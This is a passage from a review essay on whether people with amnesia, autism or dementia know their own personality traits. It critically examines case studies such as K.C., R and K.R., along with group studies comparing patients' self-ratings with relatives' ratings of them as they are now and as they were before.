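The teacher's ratings of R.J. are useful because they come from outside the family, although teachers talk to parents and tell pupils what they are like. Other research on autism gives mixed evidence on whether R.J. could have learned what he was like from other people. Robinson and colleagues found that autistic participants thought someone close to them, usually a relative, knew more about their behaviour than they did themselves, while comparison participants thought both knew about equally well. This suggests that R.J. might readily have accepted his mother's opinion of him. But the autistic participants in *Adults with Autism Are Less Accurate at Predicting How Their Personality Traits* were worse than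 others at guessing what strangers would think of them, so autistic people may miss some of the subtler hints others give. If R.J. relied on other people's opinions of him, those people probably had to state them outright.

### Learning a trait and keeping it

Klein and colleagues draw two conclusions from R.J. The much better supported one is that people can acquire knowledge of their own traits without conscious access to memories of events. The evidence is good but scattered. R.J. has the best evidence of accuracy, from two informants, but his memory problem is the hardest to interpret. H.C.'s amnesia is well documented and her ratings were very consistent, but nobody checked their accuracy. Valentine and Jocelyn come closest to combining well-documented amnesia with evidence of accuracy, but their questionnaire measures how favourably people see themselves as well as what they think they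 are like. Giving H.C. the 60 words that D.B. rated, and asking both a parent and a friend to rate her, would supply most of the missing evidence.

Klein and colleagues also conclude that the mind has a special system for learning about one's own personality. Brain injuries in adulthood can't establish this, because damage may destroy one store of knowledge and spare another even if the person learned both in the same way. D.B., for example, might have learned about his character in the same way he learned about history. R.J. apparently never acquired the usual knowledge of animals and foods, so his difficulty lay in learning. Klein and colleagues infer that he learned about himself by other means. But he may simply have had more practice learning about himself than about the size of cows. He also had a stable opinion about cows that other people don't share, so he had learned something about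 them.

Even the better-supported conclusion doesn't establish how R.J. came to know his own personality. He might have formed opinions of himself as events unfolded, or his brain might have drawn on traces of past events that he could not consciously recall. He may also have had no stored opinions and worked out each answer by imagining how he would act, as *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* proposes for amnesic patients. Early damage doesn't clearly rule this out. *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* (Hurley, Maguire and Vargha-Khadem, 2011) found that H.C. could imagine such scenes, although an earlier study had found her impaired.

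Healthy children may learn about themselves in yet another way. Ross, Hutchison and Cunningham (2024), in *The self‐memory system*, collected self-descriptions and memories from 379 Scottish children aged three to eleven, and found that the two grew together in volume and complexity and were closely associated. Children who can remember an event, such as last week's quarrel, presumably use it to learn about themselves. The association may also depend partly on how self-knowledge was measured, because H.C. had difficulty describing herself at length but not rating herself.

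## Amnesic patients whose personality changed after the injury

D.B. and W.J. seem to have had much the same personality after their injuries as before, so their accurate ratings could rest entirely on old knowledge. To test whether people can update that knowledge, researchers need patients who lost their memory and whose personality also changed. Few such patients appear in the literature, and the results conflict. K.C., whom Tulving studied, seems to have known what his personality was like after his accident, but seven patients in a later study described themselves more as they used to be than as they had become.

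### Rating the same person twice

Researchers need an informant who knew the patient before the injury and can rate his personality both as it was then and as it is now. They then check which of the informant's two ratings is closer to the patient's current self-ratings.

Suppose a daughter says whether each of 60 trait words describes her father, first as he was before his injury and then as he is now. Much of a person's character stays the same even after a dramatic change, so her answers match for 48 words and differ for 12. The table shows how three imaginary fathers would score if they agreed with her about the 48 words.

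| Father | Matches with her description of him now | Matches with her description of him before |
|---|---|---|
| Has noticed every change | 60 (100%) | 48 (80%) |
| Has noticed half the changes | 54 (90%) | 54 (90%) |
| Has noticed none | 48 (80%) | 60 (100%) |

The father who has learned nothing about himself since the injury still matches the present description 80% of the time. High agreement with an informant's current ratings is therefore no evidence of updating unless we also know how well the patient matches the informant's ratings of the past. Only the 12 words that changed can show whether the father has updated, and 12 is a small sample. If he matched the present description on nine of them, he would seem to have updated, but tossing a coin for each word would produce at least nine matches about 7% of the time.

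### K.C. before and after the accident

K.C. (Kent Cochrane) was 30 when he had his motorcycle accident in October 1981. In *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory*, Gao, Keith and colleagues (2020) describe him before the accident as a boisterous, carefree man who worked at a manufacturing plant, spent late nights in bars and travelled to Mardi Gras with his fraternity brothers. He took risks that probably contributed to several earlier mishaps.

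He was unconscious for three days, and surgeons removed a pool of blood pressing on the left side of his brain. After about a week he appeared to recognise his mother. He went home after six months, and it became clear that he could not retain new information or relive anything from his past. Visits to his old houses and schools brought nothing back. He could still read, converse and reason, and he kept most of the facts he had known before the accident.

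The accident changed his character too. Davidson, Drouin and colleagues (2012), in *Memory as Social Glue*, found that he was polite, friendly and cooperative but "somewhat tranquil and reserved", and that he rarely started conversations. They report that he and others described his former self as thrill-seeking and extroverted.

In a study Tulving published in 1993, K.C.'s self-ratings showed 78% agreement between sessions and 73% agreement with his mother. According to Klein and colleagues, his answers reflected his personality after the accident, not before it. They take this as evidence that people can update their trait summaries without recalling events, and contrast him with K.R., the woman with Alzheimer's disease whose self-ratings were out of date.

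The inference depends on how much better K.C.'s ratings fitted his present personality than his past one, and Klein and colleagues give no figure for the past. Without that figure, the 73% match with the present does not show whether he had learned how his personality had changed. Suppose K.C. had answered yes or no, and his mother thought he had changed on a fifth of the words. If he agreed with her about his present self 73% of the time on both changed and unchanged words, he would match her description of his former self about 64% of the time. But a man who had learned nothing since the accident, and who matched her description of his former self 88% of the time on both kinds of words, would also score 73% for the present.

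Davidson and colleagues remark that K.C. himself described his old personality. He knew that he had once sought thrills, though he could not remember a single one. If he learned that he had become quiet, the new knowledge did not erase the old. A single running average, of the kind the summary account allows, would have blended his earlier and later personalities into a moderately adventurous one. He must have kept separate descriptions of the two periods, or else other people had told him what he used to be like.

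K.C.'s family may also have told him about the present, as families may do for people with developmental amnesia. He lived with his parents, and Davidson and colleagues counted five close relationships in his life, four of them within his immediate family. He had made no new close friends in the three decades since the accident. His mother could therefore have taught him the same opinion that she later wrote on the questionnaire.

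### Seven patients who described an earlier self

*Who Are You?* (2021) reports on seven people with damage to the medial temporal lobes and a rare, severe form of anterograde amnesia. They filled in the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, five times over a year, and their carers also used it to rate them. The patients' answers stayed stable but differed from the carers' ratings. The differences were smaller when the carers rated the patients as they had been before the injury.

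The researchers concluded that the patients' view of themselves was "stuck in the past". In their view, people can keep a stable sense of who they are without forming new declarative memories, whether episodic or semantic, but may need such memories to update it.

Carers' ratings of patients before the injury fit the patients' self-ratings better than carers' current ratings do, but the patients may still have partly updated their view of themselves. Suppose a carer rates a patient's extraversion at 4 out of 5 before the injury and 2 now, and the patient rates himself 3.2. His self-rating is closer to the carer's older score, but if he would have rated himself 4 before the injury, it has moved two-fifths of the way towards the carer's current score. Only a questionnaire he had filled in before the injury could show this, and hardly any patients have one.

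One patient with the same problem has a fuller published description. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage*, tested R, a 57-year-old man who had survived a severe viral infection of the brain in 1980. He has profound anterograde amnesia. R completed the Big Five Inventory twice, a year apart, and his answers to the individual items correlated at .75, slightly better than the .71 for 53 healthy people over the same interval. His mother and sister disagreed with him on three of the five traits:

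| Trait | R's view of himself | His mother's and sister's view |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Introverted | More extraverted |
| Agreeableness | Average | High |
| Conscientiousness | Average | Low |

The researchers, who had dealt with R over two decades, also found him outgoing. His family said he had been more introverted and reserved before the illness, so his description of himself was somewhat closer to his earlier personality. The paper reports no separate questionnaire about his former self, so this comparison is less formal than the one in *Who Are You?*. R may be one of the seven patients, since he fits their description and took the same questionnaire over the same length of time. It would therefore be unwise to count him as an eighth case.

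R described himself as less agreeable and less sociable than his relatives did. He overrated only his conscientiousness, so vanity does not explain his mistakes.

R became more outgoing and K.C. more withdrawn. If K.C.'s ratings reflected his new personality, both men presumably described themselves as reserved, which happened to be true of K.C. Perhaps a person who cannot remember any recent party or conversation tends to conclude that he keeps to himself. That would explain why K.C. was accurate and R was not, even if K.C. had not updated his self-knowledge and R was not relying on outdated knowledge. Two patients are too few to test this, but researchers could check whether people with severe amnesia generally rate themselves as quieter than their families rate them.

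R had learned some things about himself since his illness. He described himself as a "normal person with a bad memory", though he underestimated how bad it was. But he did not know he had lost his sense of smell. When the researchers blindfolded him and held a lemon under his nose, he could not identify it. When they removed the blindfold, he insisted that he could smell it perfectly well, and explained, "I guess sight makes things easier."

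Philippi and colleagues suggest that the infection may have destroyed the part of the brain that would have registered the loss. If so, R missed this change for a reason other than amnesia. The same could be true of changes in his personality, especially since his damage extended well beyond the medial temporal lobes, into the insula and the medial prefrontal cortex. It would be useful to compare him with patients whose personality changed after a brain injury but whose memory is good. If they also describe themselves as they were before the injury, amnesia is probably not the cause.

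### Possible reasons for the conflict

K.C. may have had more functioning memory tissue left than R, whose infection had damaged the entire medial temporal lobe on both sides. Scans had suggested that K.C. had also lost nearly all of his hippocampus, but at autopsy Gao and colleagues unexpectedly found that some parts had survived, including much of one region towards the back on the right. They don't claim that the surviving tissue explains what K.C. knew about himself.

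He could learn some new facts. Gao and colleagues report that he picked up computer-related knowledge, some vocabulary and the names of some people who had become famous. This learning usually took many repetitions with little competing material, and he often could not apply what he had learned in a new situation. Davidson and colleagues report that, on a standard interview about the facts of his life, he scored 16 out of 21 for childhood and 13.5 for early adulthood. His score for recent life was 8, which is poor but well above zero.

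K.C. was exposed to his own quietness every day, so slow learning of facts might have been enough for him to revise his opinion of himself, even though he forgot each day. This would reconcile his case with *Who Are You?*, which draws its conclusion about declarative memory as a whole. Updating might require the ability to form new semantic memories but not new episodic ones. Gao and colleagues list trait self-knowledge among the things K.C. learned, but they cite Tulving's study for it, so their paper adds no independent evidence on this point.

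K.C. and R also differed in how much they remembered of their earlier lives. K.C. could not remember any event of his life. R's retrograde amnesia was worst for the ten years before his illness, and his self-image seems to draw on what he kept from childhood and early adulthood. When R asks himself whether he is sociable, he may still remember being a shy young man. K.C. had no such memories to support his old opinion of himself. A complete loss of the past could therefore make it easier to update one's self-image, since no memory would contradict the new description. A simple first test would be to sort the seven patients by how much they could recall of their lives before the injury.

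Time since the injury is a less promising explanation. Tulving published his results within 12 years of K.C.'s accident, while R still thought of himself as an introvert about three decades after his illness. If people with severe amnesia only needed more time to learn how their personality had changed, R should have been more likely than K.C. to do so.

The questionnaires differed too. K.C. judged single words, and Tulving counted matches. The Big Five Inventory has 44 items and combines them into five scores, some of which amnesia may alter directly. A patient who forgets appointments and promises will seem careless to his carer, however hard he tries. If the carer rates him as less conscientious than before, the rating may reflect his memory more than his character, and he may reasonably think he is as conscientious as ever.

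Carers who miss the person the patient used to be may also remember him too favourably, and the patient may flatter himself. R flattered himself about as much as other men of his age. Given 270 trait words, he called 38% of the positive ones and none of the negative ones very much like him. Patients' self-ratings could therefore match carers' ratings of their earlier personality better than ratings of their current one partly because both are too favourable. R's errors do not follow that pattern, but the other patients' might.

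Finally, K.C. may have had more change to notice. His shift from thrill-seeking to placid would have been obvious to anybody around him. Damage centred on the hippocampus does not always have such effects. Davidson and colleagues describe another amnesic man, D.A., who remained as warm and gregarious as before, and for him the two sets of ratings would have been nearly identical. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* includes before-and-after ratings of five patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides, made by relatives who had known them for an average of 32 years. The patients had changed most in how easily they felt overwhelmed, by an average of 2.4 points (±2.1), and had also become noticeably more dependent.

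Those changes are real, but a patient could easily see them as part of his situation rather than his personality. A man who needs his wife to tell him what day it is has become dependent, but he may not think of himself as a dependent person. The Big Five Inventory also has no separate score for dependency. Before concluding that a patient has failed to update his view of himself, researchers need to know how much he has changed on the traits they ask about, and whether someone with normal memory would have noticed.

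### How much K.C. can prove

The seven patients who failed to update their self-knowledge show that an accurate, current self-image should not be expected after severe damage to the medial temporal lobes. They do not refute K.C.'s case, if it is sound, because they might lack some other ability that he had kept.

Researchers tested K.C. in more than 25 published studies, but the evidence that he knew his new personality comes from only one, in which his mother was the sole informant. *Who Are You?* used much the same before-and-after comparison with more patients and got the opposite result. No published study appears to have repeated K.C.'s result in another person with equally complete amnesia. It seems fair to treat his case as a good reason to think that updating without recall is possible, and the seven patients as better evidence about what usually happens.

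K.C. died in 2014, so any further test would need a similar patient. Researchers could ask a relative and an old friend who seldom sees the family to rate the patient's personality before the injury and now. They could then score only the traits on which both informants saw a change. If the patient's self-ratings matched the friend's ratings on those traits, it would be much harder to argue that he was repeating what he had heard at home.

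## Alzheimer's patients who describe their former selves

Alzheimer's disease can change a person's character as well as damage her memory, so it offers another test of whether people update their knowledge of their own traits when those traits change. The most detailed case is K.R., a 76-year-old woman who had been a high school guidance counsellor for 35 years. Klein, Cosmides and Costabile (2003), in *Preserved Knowledge of Self in a Case of Alzheimer's Dementia*, report that she could not name a pencil or put the numbers on a clock face. She sometimes believed that her late husband was alive, and her estimates of how long she had lived in her care home ranged from two months to 14 years. She scored 9 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory, orientation and language on which a score below 23 is definitely abnormal.

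K.R. answered yes or no to questions such as whether "stubborn" described her, then again two weeks later. The two sets of answers correlated at .86. Her daughter and a carer at the home then rated her on the same words, and neither's ratings matched hers closely. Her family said that her personality had changed dramatically during the illness and that she seemed unaware of the change. The researchers therefore asked her daughter and son-in-law to describe her as she had been before the illness.

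| Informant | Correlation with K.R.'s self-ratings: K.R. now | Correlation with K.R.'s self-ratings: K.R. before the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter | .31 | .59 |
| Carer | −.11 | had not known her |
| Son-in-law | not reported | .79 |

Klein and colleagues concluded that K.R. knew her own personality well, but that her knowledge was out of date.

The researchers also checked that the informants were competent judges of personality. The carer's ratings of two healthy residents correlated with their self-ratings at .72 and .53, and the daughter passed a similar check with her husband (.61).

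The paper does not give the number of trait words, but its significance levels imply about 25. With so few, the 95% interval for K.R.'s agreement with her daughter runs from about −.10 to .63 for the present-day ratings and from .25 to .80 for the ratings of her earlier self. These intervals overlap too much for the daughter's ratings alone to show that K.R.'s self-description fits her past better than her present. The son-in-law's .79 is more impressive, but there is no present-day rating from him to compare it with. The researchers also did not repeat the check for generic flattery that they had used with D.B., so some of the agreement about the past may be only because K.R. and her relatives all described her favourably.

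### People K.R. knew before and after

K.R. also rated her daughter's personality, and her ratings correlated with the daughter's self-ratings at .65. D.B.'s correlation on the same kind of test was only .23. So K.R. had kept her knowledge of at least two people's personalities. This fits better with a store of knowledge about personality in general than with one reserved for the self.

She did much worse at rating her carer, whom she had known for two and a half years. Her ratings of him correlated at only .18 with his ratings of himself, and at .34 with the ratings she gave him two weeks later. Two healthy women of about her age, who lived in the same home and had known him for about as long, gave ratings that correlated with his own at .73 and .68.

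K.R.'s low consistency in describing the carer suggests that she had no settled opinion of the carer. Her opinion of herself seems to have been settled, though it no longer fitted. We would expect this of someone who could still consult old knowledge about people but could not add to it.

### Comparing groups with their relatives' memories

Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues (2005) tested 10 people with early Alzheimer's disease, 12 with frontotemporal dementia and 11 healthy older adults in *Self awareness and personality change in dementia*. Frontotemporal dementia damages the front of the brain and usually alters behaviour before it seriously affects memory. Participants described their current personality on a questionnaire with eight scales, on which ten points equal one standard deviation in the general population. A close relative completed the questionnaire twice, describing the participant's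 personality at present and before the disease.

The table shows the patients' average self-rating minus their relatives' average rating on five of the scales. A figure near zero means that, on average, patients and relatives agreed.

| Scale | Alzheimer's: relative's view now | Alzheimer's: relative's view before | Frontotemporal: relative's view now | Frontotemporal: relative's view before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
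| Assured | 6.1 | −10.8 | 8.9 | −7.1 |
| Submissive | −12.3 | 0.5 | −15.4 | 1.2 |
| Extraverted | 8.8 | 0.7 | 18.8 | −2.6 |
| Introverted | −3.1 | 3.6 | −20.7 | 1.3 |
| Cold-hearted | 0.3 | −5.7 | −15.5 | −4.8 |

Rankin and colleagues judged that the frontotemporal patients' self-ratings were closer to their relatives' descriptions of the past than of the present on six of the eight scales, although on one of these, assurance, the margin was slightly under the two points that the researchers required. The Alzheimer's patients' self-ratings were closer to the past on four scales, closer to the present on two, and too close to call on the other two. The healthy group's self-ratings were not closer to the past on any scale.

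The gaps between self-ratings and relatives' current ratings, summed across all eight scales, averaged 147 points for patients with frontotemporal dementia, 95 for Alzheimer's patients and 69 for healthy people. The Alzheimer's patients did not differ reliably from the healthy group, but a real difference could easily go undetected in groups of 10 and 11.

The Alzheimer's patients seem to have noticed some changes in themselves and missed others. Their relatives thought they had become 17 points less assured. The patients rated themselves 11 points below the relatives' rating of their former assurance, as if they had noticed almost two-thirds of the drop. Some of this difference may be ordinary modesty, since healthy participants also rated themselves about five points less assured than relatives remembered them. The relatives also thought the patients had become 13 points more submissive,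 but the patients had apparently noticed almost none of that change. This is odd because assurance and submissiveness are opposite ends of one dimension on this questionnaire. Patients who had stored nothing new about themselves should have missed both changes.

These are group averages, however, so a gap of zero doesn't mean that any one patient described his former self accurately. If one man overrates his old sociability by ten points and another underrates his by ten, the average gap is zero even though both are wrong. *Neural substrates of socioemotional self-awareness in neurodegenerative disease* has the same limitation. Patients with frontotemporal or semantic dementia rated their own concern for others, and the average gap between their ratings and their relatives' accounts of how they used to be was only 0.25 points. But the standard deviation was 6.1, so many of them must have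 been several points out. K.R.'s correlations are better evidence in this respect, because they compare the pattern of one person's traits with the pattern her relatives remembered.

### Why Jedidi's patients do not fit a frozen picture

Jedidi, Feyers and colleagues (2014), in *Dorsomedial prefrontal metabolism and unawareness of current characteristics of personality traits*, compared how 37 people with Alzheimer's disease rated their own personality with how their relatives rated it. The two sets of ratings differed much more than they did for healthy people. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*, a review, reports that the patients' view of their current personality differed significantly from their relatives' view of both the present and the past. The patients also reported about as much change over the previous ten years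 as healthy people did. The review takes these results as evidence against the idea that patients are wrong about themselves because they have failed to update their self-image. If they had simply kept an old picture of themselves, they should have matched their relatives' descriptions of the past and thought that they had not changed.

This seems too quick, because a patient's personality may have changed during those ten years but before the illness. A man might, for example, have become more easy-going after he retired and then fallen ill three years ago, with his picture of himself unchanged since the illness began. Asked about the past decade, he would correctly say that he had mellowed. His description of himself now would match neither his wife's memory of him ten years ago nor her view of him today. He would therefore produce Jedidi's results even though his self-image was frozen.

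Jedidi's study is evidence against the idea that patients see themselves as they were ten years ago, but not against the idea that their self-image stopped changing when the disease began. Rankin and colleagues avoided this problem by asking relatives about the time before the disease. Jedidi's patients may also have had a partly updated self-image, or they may have reported change because they assumed that anybody changes in ten years.

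Jedidi and colleagues explained the patients' errors differently. They found that the errors were mainly associated with difficulty in taking another person's point of view. Université de Liège's *Self-unconsciousness* (2013) gives the example of a man judging, "My wife thinks I am an angry person." Someone who cannot work out what his wife thinks of him loses one of the best ways to correct his view of himself.

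An earlier study from the same university shows how hard this is to measure. In *Perspective taking to assess self-personality*, Ruby, Collette and colleagues (2008) asked 14 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy older people to rate themselves and a relative on 40 adjectives, and then to predict the relative's answers. The patients predicted 44% of the answers correctly and the healthy group 51%, a statistically reliable difference. The patients' self-descriptions matched the relative's 44% of the time and the healthy group's 50%, which was not a reliable difference.

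These percentages are puzzling. The researchers say they reduced the four possible answers to two before counting matches, in which case random answers would match about 50% of the time. Either the healthy people knew themselves no better than chance, which is hard to believe, or something else lowered the scores. The patients were also 11 years older on average.

Scoring both the self-ratings and the predictions against the same relative's answers, as Ruby and colleagues did, also creates a statistical problem. If the relative is a poor judge, the patient will seem both unaware of himself and bad at taking another point of view, so the two scores will rise and fall together. If Jedidi and colleagues scored their patients in the same way, this may explain some of the link they found.

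### Recent evidence about everyday abilities

Some larger and more recent studies examine patients' abilities rather than their personalities. *Trajectories of cognitive and perceived functional decline in people with dementia* (2023) followed people with mild to moderate dementia for two years. The patients lowered their ratings of their own ability to manage everyday tasks, but by less than their informants did. The informants' ratings also fell faster than the patients' scores on cognitive tests, so the informants may have exaggerated the decline. Either way, the patients had evidently learned something new about themselves.

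In *Additive effect of patient anosognosia and theory of mind deficit* (2026), 57 people with Alzheimer's disease rated their own competence an average of 10.9 points higher than their informants did, while 42 healthy people rated theirs 5.3 points lower. The patients' standard deviation was 20.2, more than twice that of the healthy group. Some patients must therefore have rated themselves no higher than their informants did, so K.R. cannot represent everyone with the disease. A person may also learn that she can no longer manage her money but not that she has become irritable. An unpaid bill is easier to notice than a change of temper, and other people are more likely to mention it.

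Unawareness could also mislead researchers who rely on self-ratings alone. Terracciano, An and colleagues (2017), in *Personality Change in the Preclinical Phase of Alzheimer Disease*, followed 2,046 older adults for up to 36 years and found no significant change in self-rated personality before cognitive impairment or dementia began. The researchers, quoted by MDedge, warned that such ratings might "reflect premorbid functioning more than current traits".

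### Failing to store a change or failing to see it

Suppose a man with Alzheimer's disease shouts at his wife over a lost key. He may realise that he was harsh but forget the incident before it can affect his opinion of himself. Or he may never realise that he was harsh, in which case remembering the scene perfectly would not help. In both cases he will go on describing himself as patient, so we can't tell from his out-of-date self-description which problem he has.

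*Unawareness of Illness in Neurological Disorders* describes the hypothesis of a "petrified self", in which memory problems prevent patients from updating what they know about their performance, so they rely on past experience. It contrasts this with research that attributes unawareness to poor executive function, the abilities people use to plan and to monitor what they are doing.

K.R.'s failure to learn about her carer favours the memory explanation, because being unable to see her own faults would not have stopped her from learning that he was cheerful or shy. The seven amnesic patients who described their earlier selves also support this explanation, since they did not have dementia. But the review that cites Jedidi's results favours a failure of judgement for K.R., suggesting that she might have imagined correctly how she would act but not grasped how other people would see it. This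 could explain her self-ratings, and her poor memory could separately explain her ignorance of the carer, so she may well have had both problems.

The best evidence that people can misjudge their own personalities without having a bad memory comes from frontotemporal dementia. In *Cognition and behaviour in frontotemporal dementia with and without amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, 15 patients with the behavioural form and their informants rated how much the patients had changed. The median score for increased apathy was 1 from patients and 38 from informants. For disinhibition (acting without restraint), the medians were 0 and 19. Rankin's frontotemporal patients also described themselves less accurately than her Alzheimer's patients, who would normally have had worse memories. Alzheimer's patients may still fail for a different reason, but we cannot infer a failure of memory just because a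 patient describes his former self.

Comparing self-ratings with ratings of other people may not separate the explanations. *Neuroanatomy of impaired self-awareness in Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment* reports that 17 Alzheimer's patients disagreed with their study partners more than healthy people did when rating themselves, but not when rating the partners. The patients could have had a specific difficulty in judging themselves. They could also have relied on old knowledge of both people, which would still have been accurate for the partners because they had presumably not changed much. K.R.'s knowledge of her daughter raises the same problem.

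A better comparison would use someone whose personality had changed since the patient fell ill, such as a husband who had become gloomy after a stroke. If the patient still described him as cheerful, she would probably have trouble storing new information about anyone. If she recognized the change in him but not in herself, the trouble would lie in how she judged herself.

Existing data allow a rough test of whether patients cannot see their own faults. If so, they should miss changes for the worse but notice changes for the better. Rankin's Alzheimer's patients partly fit this prediction. Their relatives thought they had become six points less cold-hearted, and the patients' self-ratings matched the new level almost exactly. The patients did not notice that they had become more submissive and less outgoing. But they seemed to notice much of their loss of assurance, which was also a change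 for the worse.

The most direct test would be to film the patient during an ordinary family argument and have her rate her behaviour while she watched the recording. She would not need to remember anything for more than a few seconds. If she said she was being rude but called herself polite again the next morning, she would have failed to store what she had learned. If she watched herself shouting and saw nothing rude in it, the problem would be her judgement, and the researchers could show her an actor behaving the same way to find out whether she misjudged other people too.

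## Three explanations of accurate ratings without recall

Suppose a man with severe amnesia rates himself as patient, and his wife agrees. He may have a stored summary of his patience, which he updated each time he kept or lost his temper, before he forgot the occasion. Or traces of those occasions may survive in his brain and influence his answer without his noticing. Or he may have no stored opinion, and answer by imagining himself in a long queue and finding that he wouldn't mind. His rating would be the same in each case, but how well he could describe his wife's personality, and how soon he would notice if he became short-tempered, would depend on which explanation is correct.

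### Revising a summary on the spot

Sherman and Klein propose that people infer what an action implies about someone's character as they perceive it, and update their impression immediately. A man who snaps at a waiter can think slightly less of his own manners right away, and still hold that opinion after he has forgotten the incident.

People seem to manage the first step without trying. According to Sherman's *Stereotypes and Trait Inference* (2023), the psychologists Winter and Uleman showed in 1984 that people infer traits from others' behaviour without intending to or realising it. But a patient must also store the revised opinion, and amnesia might prevent that.

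Tulving's model of how the memory systems are ordered suggests that people can learn facts without episodic memory. In *Episodic and Declarative Memory*, Tulving and Markowitsch (1998) explain that new information enters semantic memory first and can reach episodic memory only through it. Once both systems hold the information, a person can retrieve it from either one without the other. Damage to episodic memory should therefore still allow a person to learn facts, while damage to semantic memory should hinder learning of both facts and events. If so, some patients will learn facts but not events, and none will show the reverse.

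Tulving and Markowitsch were commenting on three young people with developmental amnesia who had near-normal intelligence and knew a great deal about the world. The memory researchers Squire and Zola thought that the three might have learned those facts slowly, using what remained of their episodic memory. They held that learning facts and remembering events depend on the same brain structures and fail together. If they are right, someone with no memory for new events should also be unable to revise a summary of his own personality.

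Klein uses Tulving's model to explain why K.C. apparently learned about his new personality and K.R. did not. He describes K.C.'s semantic memory as "essentially uncompromised", while K.R. could no longer add to hers. This description overstates K.C.'s ability, since he learned new facts slowly, but slow learning may have been enough for him to learn how his personality had changed. Researchers could test Klein's explanation by teaching the same new facts to amnesic patients whose personalities have changed. If he is right, the patients who learn faster should have more up-to-date views of their own personalities.

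### Unconscious traces of events

The neuroscientist Perrine Ruby doubts that K.C. could have updated his self-knowledge without using any memory of what he had done. In *What would be the benefits of a collaboration* (2013), Ruby argues that people build their view of their own personality from memories of past episodes, especially dealings with other people, and that some of those memories may be unconscious. Ruby accepts that priming experiments might show that people don't activate such memories when they judge themselves. But people might still have used them earlier to form the opinion they now consult.

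Ruby cites an experiment that Mitchell published in 2006 as evidence that unconscious memories last. People had seen pictures for one to three seconds, and 17 years later those pictures still had a priming effect, even on people who did not remember taking part. The experiment does not show that hundreds of unconscious memories of quiet evenings could combine into the opinion "I am reserved".

Klein replied within two months. He argues that priming can also detect unconscious memories, so a defender of unconscious traces would have to explain why priming appears in some conditions and not in others, as the summary account can. In response to Ruby's point about forming opinions, he cites the experiments on Bob, the invented man. Students read Bob's acts one at a time on a screen, so Klein thinks they had little opportunity to draw on events already in memory.

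That last argument is weak because a student reading Bob's sixth kind act already had five others in memory, and nobody checked whether these became active again as she revised her opinion. The students got faster at judging Bob, but this does not show what information they used for each revision. Klein concedes that current methods cannot conclusively rule out that unconscious memories help form the summaries.

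### Imagining how one would act

*Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*, a 2016 review by Aurelija Juskenaite and colleagues, offers the simulation account, which requires no stored information about oneself. On this account, a patient decides whether he is autonomous by imagining a problem he has no solution for. If he feels inclined to tackle it himself before asking for help, he concludes that he is autonomous.

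On this account, a person imagines facing a problem, consults only his present readiness to act, and assumes that he is usually like that. On the exemplar account, he would instead recall a problem he had actually solved. Juskenaite and colleagues think imagining can work because the "working self" guides both imagined and real behaviour. They borrow this term from Conway, who uses it for a set of active goals that continuously regulates what a person feels and does. A man whose goals make him tackle real problems alone will feel inclined to do the same when he imagines one.

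They accept the priming evidence that healthy people usually judge themselves from a stored summary, which is faster than simulation. They propose simulation as a fallback for people whose summaries are missing or inaccessible.

### What each explanation predicts

The table adds a fourth possibility, that patients repeat what other people have told them about themselves.

| Explanation | Own personality, unchanged | Another person's personality | Own personality after a change |
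|---|---|---|---|
| Summary revised on the spot | Accurate if the summary survives | Accurate if the summary of that person survives | Out of date at first, then accurate if the patient can learn facts |
| Unconscious traces | Accurate if the traces survive | Accurate if traces of that person's behaviour survive | Out of date at first, then accurate if the patient still forms traces |
| Simulation | Accurate | No help, so ordinary memory must supply the answer | Accurate at once, if the patient judges the imagined behaviour correctly |
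| Repeating others | As accurate as what others say | As accurate as what others say | Out of date until someone mentions the change and the patient learns it |

D.B. knew his own traits but apparently not his daughter's, as the simulation account predicts, since he could feel his own inclinations but not hers. To explain this difference, the summary account has to add that the brain stores a person's own traits separately, or that D.B.'s summary of himself was more resistant to damage. The trace account has to explain why he could not use traces of his daughter's behaviour after knowing her for 48 years.

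Simulation would also explain why R.J., the autistic man, described himself with more nuance than he described his mother, father and brother. Klein and Gangi suggest that he had trouble working out how other people saw a situation, and so missed how their behaviour varied from one situation to another. He would not have had to guess his own view of a situation to imagine how he would react.

But simulation cannot be the only source of trait knowledge. It reveals only what a person is like now, and some patients also know what they used to be like. K.C. knew that he had once been a thrill-seeker, though he presumably no longer felt any such inclination. H.C. separately rated herself as she had been five years earlier. Juskenaite and colleagues limit their claim to present traits, so these cases don't contradict it, but they show that patients can store knowledge of their own character without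 being able to recall the events behind it. Such stored knowledge makes simulation less necessary to explain how D.B. knew his present character.

Juskenaite and colleagues also draw on patients whose general knowledge has decayed. In one study they cite, people with semantic dementia rated themselves much as healthy people did. But nobody asked their relatives for ratings, so the patients' answers may have looked normal but been wrong. Juskenaite and colleagues add that people with Alzheimer's disease can complete a rating scale but produce few statements when asked to describe themselves freely, and that some in the advanced stage say things like "I don't remember myself". Perhaps they rate themselves by simulation and have no stored description to recite. A simpler explanation is that rating a trait word is easier than producing one. The researchers accept that difficulty in searching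 memory explains part of the problem.

### Patients who describe a former self

If people judge their personality by simulating how they would act today, they should describe their current personality. The seven amnesic patients and K.R. described their earlier personalities instead, which is the strongest evidence against the simulation explanation.

Juskenaite and colleagues reply that simulation gives accurate answers only if the person's behaviour is stable and the person can judge it, which means grasping its consequences and how other people would see it. K.R. may have failed because her symptoms came and went, so that she felt like her old self on the day of the test. But they prefer the explanation that she imagined her behaviour correctly and didn't see what was wrong with it.

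K.R. gave much the same answers two weeks apart, which counts against the first suggestion because her symptoms would have had to be absent on both days. The second suggestion is more plausible, given the evidence from frontotemporal dementia. However, *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*, a review of research on Alzheimer's disease, puts more weight on patients' trouble remembering how past events define them.

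K.R. could also still describe her daughter accurately, which is a further problem for the reply. She could not have simulated her daughter, so she must have been able to use stored knowledge of her daughter's traits. Juskenaite and colleagues assume that K.R.'s memory problems forced her to rely on simulation when she rated herself. But if she could use stored knowledge of her daughter's traits, it is hard to see why she could not do the same for her own.

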